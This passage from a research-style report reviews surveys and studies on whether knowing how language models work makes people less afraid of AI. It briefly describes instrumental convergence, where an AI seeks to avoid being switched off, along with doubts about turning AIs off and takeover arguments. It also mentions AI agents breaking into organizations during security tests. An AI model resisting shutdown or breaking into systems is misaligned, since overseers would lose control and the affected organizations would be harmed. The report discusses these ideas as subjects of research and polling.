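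The first group avoids a problem in the study by Chen and colleagues, which compared viewers with people who had watched nothing. The fourth is necessary because some popular videos, such as many of the Spanish-language ones that Padilla examined, mention the gaps without explaining the mechanics. If the third and fourth groups became equally worried, the lesson on mechanics would not explain the third group's worry.

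The study would also have to be larger than the existing ones. Chen and colleagues planned their first experiment to detect differences of half a standard deviation, which takes about 90 people per group. A video's effect on fear of catastrophe could easily be smaller, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Detecting a fifth of a standard deviation with the same reliability would take about 525 people per group, or 2,100 altogether. A study with 120 per group would probably miss an effect of that size, and readers might wrongly conclude that explainers make no difference.

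Researchers could first ask participants which of several videos they would choose to watch, then assign the videos at random. This would show whether an explainer has a different effect on people who would choose to watch one than on people who wouldn't. They should also ask the questions again a few weeks later, because every result described here comes from people who had just finished watching, reading or chatting.

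## Whether people who know more about AI worry less

Many researchers have compared what people know about AI with how they feel about it. These comparisons can show what viewers are likely to believe before they watch a video, and whether people who already know how the models work tend to be calm about them. Because the people compared already differ, the results can't establish whether a video changed anyone's mind.

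### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI and made the full dataset public. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyzes the data, looks at the factual questions. Of those surveyed, 86 percent knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but only 39 percent knew that AI learned to write from huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules for it. People did worst on the question about what a chatbot does when someone asks it something.

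| What people think a chatbot does | Share | What an explainer would tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | The model composes an answer, which may be false |
| Guesses the next words from learned patterns | 28% | How it arrives at the guess |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Nobody wrote the response |
| Passes the question to a person who writes the answer | 6% | No person is involved |

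The worry about explainers makes most sense for viewers who imagine a thinking machine and then learn that it only predicts words. But two-thirds of the people in this survey pictured a database or a script, which can produce only what somebody put there. If these viewers learn that the model composes each answer itself, using numbers no one chose, they may conclude that AI is more capable and less predictable than they thought. They will probably also learn that models make things up, and may decide that AI is worse than the database they had imagined. So even an explainer that covers only next-token prediction could raise or lower perceived risk.

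None of the four options described a machine that thinks about the question, so the answers don't show how many people imagine one. People who do may be a minority if "thinking" includes wanting things, since participants in the study by Chen and colleagues already credited language models with very little emotion or intention.

The database answer is also less wrong than the pollsters' scoring implies, because many chatbots can look things up on the web. Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people how they work. Among regular users, 27 percent chose the guessing answer and 44 percent chose the database answer, almost the same as everyone else. Users were also no more likely than non-users to know that AI can invent facts. Only about half of each group knew this.

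Anyone with the survey's dataset could check whether people who chose "guessing" are less afraid of AI than people who chose "database", but a limited search found no published comparison. The blog post compares answers by age, education and use of AI, but not by attitude to risk. About 640 people chose "guessing" and about 1,040 chose "database". Given the survey's overall margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, the two groups would have to differ by roughly eight points on a yes-or-no question about danger before the gap clearly exceeded chance.

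### What comes to mind first

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to name the first type of AI they think of. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 3 percent mentioned search engines. Fewer than half a percent named AI agents (Pew Research Center, 2026).

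Almost no one thought of agents first, which matters for explainers because the break-ins during security tests involved agents. The first thing people think of may not be what they fear, but someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot and then watches a video about how a chatbot picks its next word may reasonably conclude that a chatbot can't do much harm, and never consider a system that runs commands for days.

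The public is already wary of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the same survey more fully. In it, 40 percent expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16 percent expected it to be positive, and most of the rest expected equal amounts of both. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Familiarity alone does not seem to calm people. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent between 2024 and 2026, but the share expecting AI to have a positive effect hardly moved over roughly the same period. The earlier figure was 17 percent, from a 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web (2026) cites, though that survey asked about the effect on the United States and not on society in general. Adults under 30 use chatbots far more than those aged 50 and over, yet more of them expect a negative effect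 on society (48 percent compared with 37 percent).

This is weak evidence against the idea that using AI reassures people, because the news about AI also changed in those years and young people have particular reasons to worry about finding work. Pew also didn't mention catastrophe in any of its published questions, so a person who expects a negative effect could be thinking about jobs, or about personal data, which 71 percent thought AI would make less secure.

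### People who see AI as magical

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking how much they had heard about it. They mainly studied receptivity, or how willing people are to use AI. Most people they polled expected those who know more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives they questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

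Across seven studies, Tully and colleagues mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. Undergraduates who scored lower on a 25-question test of AI knowledge, for example, were more willing to let a chatbot help with written assignments. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population, low scorers were more likely to prefer an AI to a human for tasks such as inventing a recipe or making up a funny story. They also agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", which partly explained their greater interest in using it. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to require human qualities. For example, people who knew more were keener on having AI check facts, though less keen on having it write an opinion piece.

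The fifth study also asked its 1,000 online participants how much they feared that AI would make us lose our humanity, turn against humans, make humans obsolete and make people lose the ability to connect with each other. Higher scorers on a 17-question test were less afraid. Each extra correct answer went with a fear score 0.09 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7, so people with 15 correct answers would average about 0.45 points lower than people with 10.

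This is the clearest sign in the literature that people who know more about AI fear it less, but the link is weak. The published statistics imply a correlation of about −0.11, so test scores account for just over 1 percent of the variation in fear. Only one of the four statements, about AI turning against humans, is clearly about losing control, and Tully and colleagues report only the combined score. The people who knew more might have been less afraid of a takeover, or just less worried about human relationships.

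In this sample, the higher scorers feared AI less but rated it as more capable of tasks such as driving a car, piloting a plane and writing a news article, so they were not calmer because they thought AI was weak. This counts against the view that knowledge reassures people by showing them that AI is mere autocomplete.

Low scorers were more afraid of AI but more willing to use it, so people's enthusiasm for a product is a poor guide to how dangerous they think it is. Appel, one of the researchers, has said that understanding AI as "just pattern-matching" can "strip away the emotional experience", a remark that Futurism quotes from The Wall Street Journal. If so, an explainer might make viewers less eager to use AI and less frightened of it. But the mechanical video in the study by Chen and colleagues seems, if anything, to have made people feel warmer towards language models.

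Tully and colleagues measured what people knew about AI but did not try to teach them more, because they thought it would be hard to change that knowledge much in a short time. They ask other researchers to test the effect of teaching. In their third study, scores on the AI test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. The study that measured fear did not include such a quiz, so the people who were less afraid may have known more in general, not just about AI. The AI tests also covered more than how AI works, including where companies use it and how to use it well. A person could score high without knowing that nobody can fully explain a model's answers.

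Other research is divided on whether people who know more about AI worry less. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies in which people who knew more about AI, or had used computers more, trusted AI more and viewed it more favorably. But *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, a later paper from the same German team, cites a 2024 study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Those people were also more educated and more interested in politics, and may have been more critical of new technology in general. The studies measure knowledge and concern in different ways, so they may not contradict each other.

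### Experts and everyone else

Experts are generally more positive about AI than the public. In Pew's 2024 research, 56 percent of AI experts expected it to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 17 percent of the public.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts in more detail. Each person read 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs", and rated how likely each was to happen within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

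| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Usefulness | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Compared with the experts, the public thought it more likely that "AI will destroy humanity" and that humans would lose control of it. So the people who knew most about AI were less worried about something close to catastrophic risk, at least over ten years.

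The two groups differed in much more than knowledge, though. About 78 percent of the experts were men, compared with 48 percent of the public, and the experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. The researchers recruited the experts partly through their own professional contacts. They wrote to about 450 people and invited them to forward the survey, so the true response rate can't be calculated.

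The experts also seem to have given risks less weight relative to benefits than the public did. When the researchers predicted each person's overall opinion from perceived risks and benefits, benefits counted about three times as much as risks for the experts and about twice as much for the public. A lesson on attention layers might change what viewers think the risks are, but there is no obvious reason it would change how much they care about risk compared with benefit.

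### What AI researchers worry about most

A team at University College London surveyed a much larger group of researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports how 3,718 of them answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" They worked in universities, companies and governments in more than 90 countries. Karanam read and sorted most of the answers by hand, and an answer could apparently count under more than one heading.

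| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| "Black box" models | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Karanam calls this a "clear corrective" to media hype about human extinction. It is good evidence that few AI researchers worry about extinction more than anything else, but poor evidence that they dismiss it, because respondents were asked only for their biggest worry. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of ending civilization could still name misinformation, which is already doing harm. The categories also don't match California's definition of catastrophic risk, since "malicious use" could include both biological weapons and fake videos. Karanam notes that few people who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant. The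 article gives no response rate.

More researchers named the public's misunderstanding of AI than named existential risk. One complained that people mistake today's AI for something intelligent, when the term is "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Another thought people should know roughly how AI works, as they do with a washing machine. Anyone with these views who makes an explainer will probably want viewers to be less impressed by AI.

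According to the summary of the full survey report from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025), researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, meaning they assume that people distrust a technology because they don't know enough about it. The 2024 study by Lee and others is one reason to doubt that assumption. The summary also says that researchers care less than the public does about explaining AI's outputs. This makes it harder to argue that understanding the models' opacity alarms people, since researchers understand it best. They may have become used to it, or people bothered by it may be less likely to become researchers.

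Researchers who aren't worried about AI don't necessarily think it is weak. According to Tech Brew (2025), researchers in the London survey who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Critics of explainers are concerned about a different reason for dismissing risk, the belief that AI won't become very powerful.

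Asking researchers for a probability gives a different impression. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power. Among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. A researcher who answers 5 percent thinks such an outcome is unlikely but has not dismissed it.

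About 15 percent of the researchers contacted for the 2023 survey responded, and nobody knows whether the rest were more or less worried. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead researcher, the group ran another round in 2024 but had not yet published the results. The 2023 figures come from well before AI agents broke into real organizations and solved famous mathematical problems.

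*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also shows how much the answers depend on who is asked. It reports a survey of the audience at a public event about AI at Harvard, which used a slightly altered version of the question. Before the event began, the average answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the mean among AI researchers. People who choose to attend such an event clearly differ from people who write machine learning papers, and people who choose to watch an explainer may differ from both.

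### Knowing the machine and knowing the argument

Knowing how a model works is different from knowing why some people think it could be dangerous. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure both kinds of knowledge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 of them (about 10 percent) responded. Participants said how well they knew four technical terms, such as "logistic regression", and four terms from safety research.

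One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off, because those aims help with almost any goal. This idea is a central step in many arguments that AI could take over. Almost all the participants knew what logistic regression was, but 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and just 21 percent said they knew it well or fairly well.

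Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements are directly relevant to the dispute over explainers.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
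| We can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Since 43 percent thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have thought both. "Overstated" can mean that the risk is real but smaller than people claim, so calling the risks overstated is not the same as dismissing them.

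Experts who knew the safety terms were more worried. For example, 15 percent of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. However, the most worried experts in the same group knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

Field suggests that much of the skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than real disagreement. That could be right, but people also read about what already worries them, and safety researchers learn safety terms as part of their job. Judging from the percentages and averages in the paper, the sample included only seven or eight safety researchers. They knew the terms better than everyone else and were far more worried, so they could account for much of the correlation. Even with them included, familiarity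 with instrumental convergence explains only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

The survey also included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about alignment and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner that imagines the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again, and their views hardly changed, whichever text they had read.

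If skepticism came mainly from unfamiliarity, reading a good argument should have reduced it at least a little. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, which is enough to detect only a very large effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, and the readers already had firm views about AI. A viewer who has never thought about the subject might be much easier to persuade.

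Some of the written answers closely resemble the arguments that viewers hear. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Newport makes the same argument. Another expert said it was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. Both may well have understood next-token prediction perfectly, but they reached different views of the danger because they disagreed about which systems the warnings refer to.

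### How knowledge can look reassuring when it isn't

People who like technology tend to learn about it, as the nanotechnology polls showed, and they may have been less worried from the start. This alone can make it look as if knowledge reduces worry. Suppose half of a group of 2,000 people are technology enthusiasts, and 20 percent of the enthusiasts and 50 percent of the others worry about AI. Suppose also that learning how a language model works doesn't change how much anyone worries.

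| | Worried, among those who know the mechanics | Worried, among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 enthusiasts | 120 of 600 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| 1,000 others | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Everyone | 220 of 800 (27.5%) | 480 of 1,200 (40%) |

A pollster who looked only at the bottom row would find that people who know the mechanics are 12.5 percentage points less likely to worry, even though the knowledge had no effect. The same error can hide an effect in the opposite direction. If learning the mechanics made an extra 5 percent of each group worry, 260 of the 800 people who know them (32.5 percent) would be worried, still a smaller share than among everyone else. The pollster might then report that explainers reduce worry when every one of them had increased it.

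Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who are equally enthusiastic about AI, if they have measured enthusiasm. But they can never be sure they have measured every difference that matters, and professional experts differ from other people in many ways. AI researchers chose the field, have had years of technical training and often earn their living from AI. Some people who found the technology alarming may have avoided the field or left it, while others became safety researchers because they were alarmed.

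Where researchers work may matter less than critics of the industry suppose, at least for the most extreme fears. Karanam found that about the same share of researchers in companies and universities named existential risk as their main worry. Where they work does seem to matter for other questions. According to Tech Brew, 25 percent of researchers in industry thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public, while academics were even more likely than the public to want companies to get permission first. Academics and company researchers presumably understand the models about equally well, so knowledge of the mechanics can't explain the difference between them.

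Knowledge of how language models work also can't explain why leading researchers disagree so widely about extinction. Field mentions Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has put it below 1 percent. Both already know that a language model predicts the next token.
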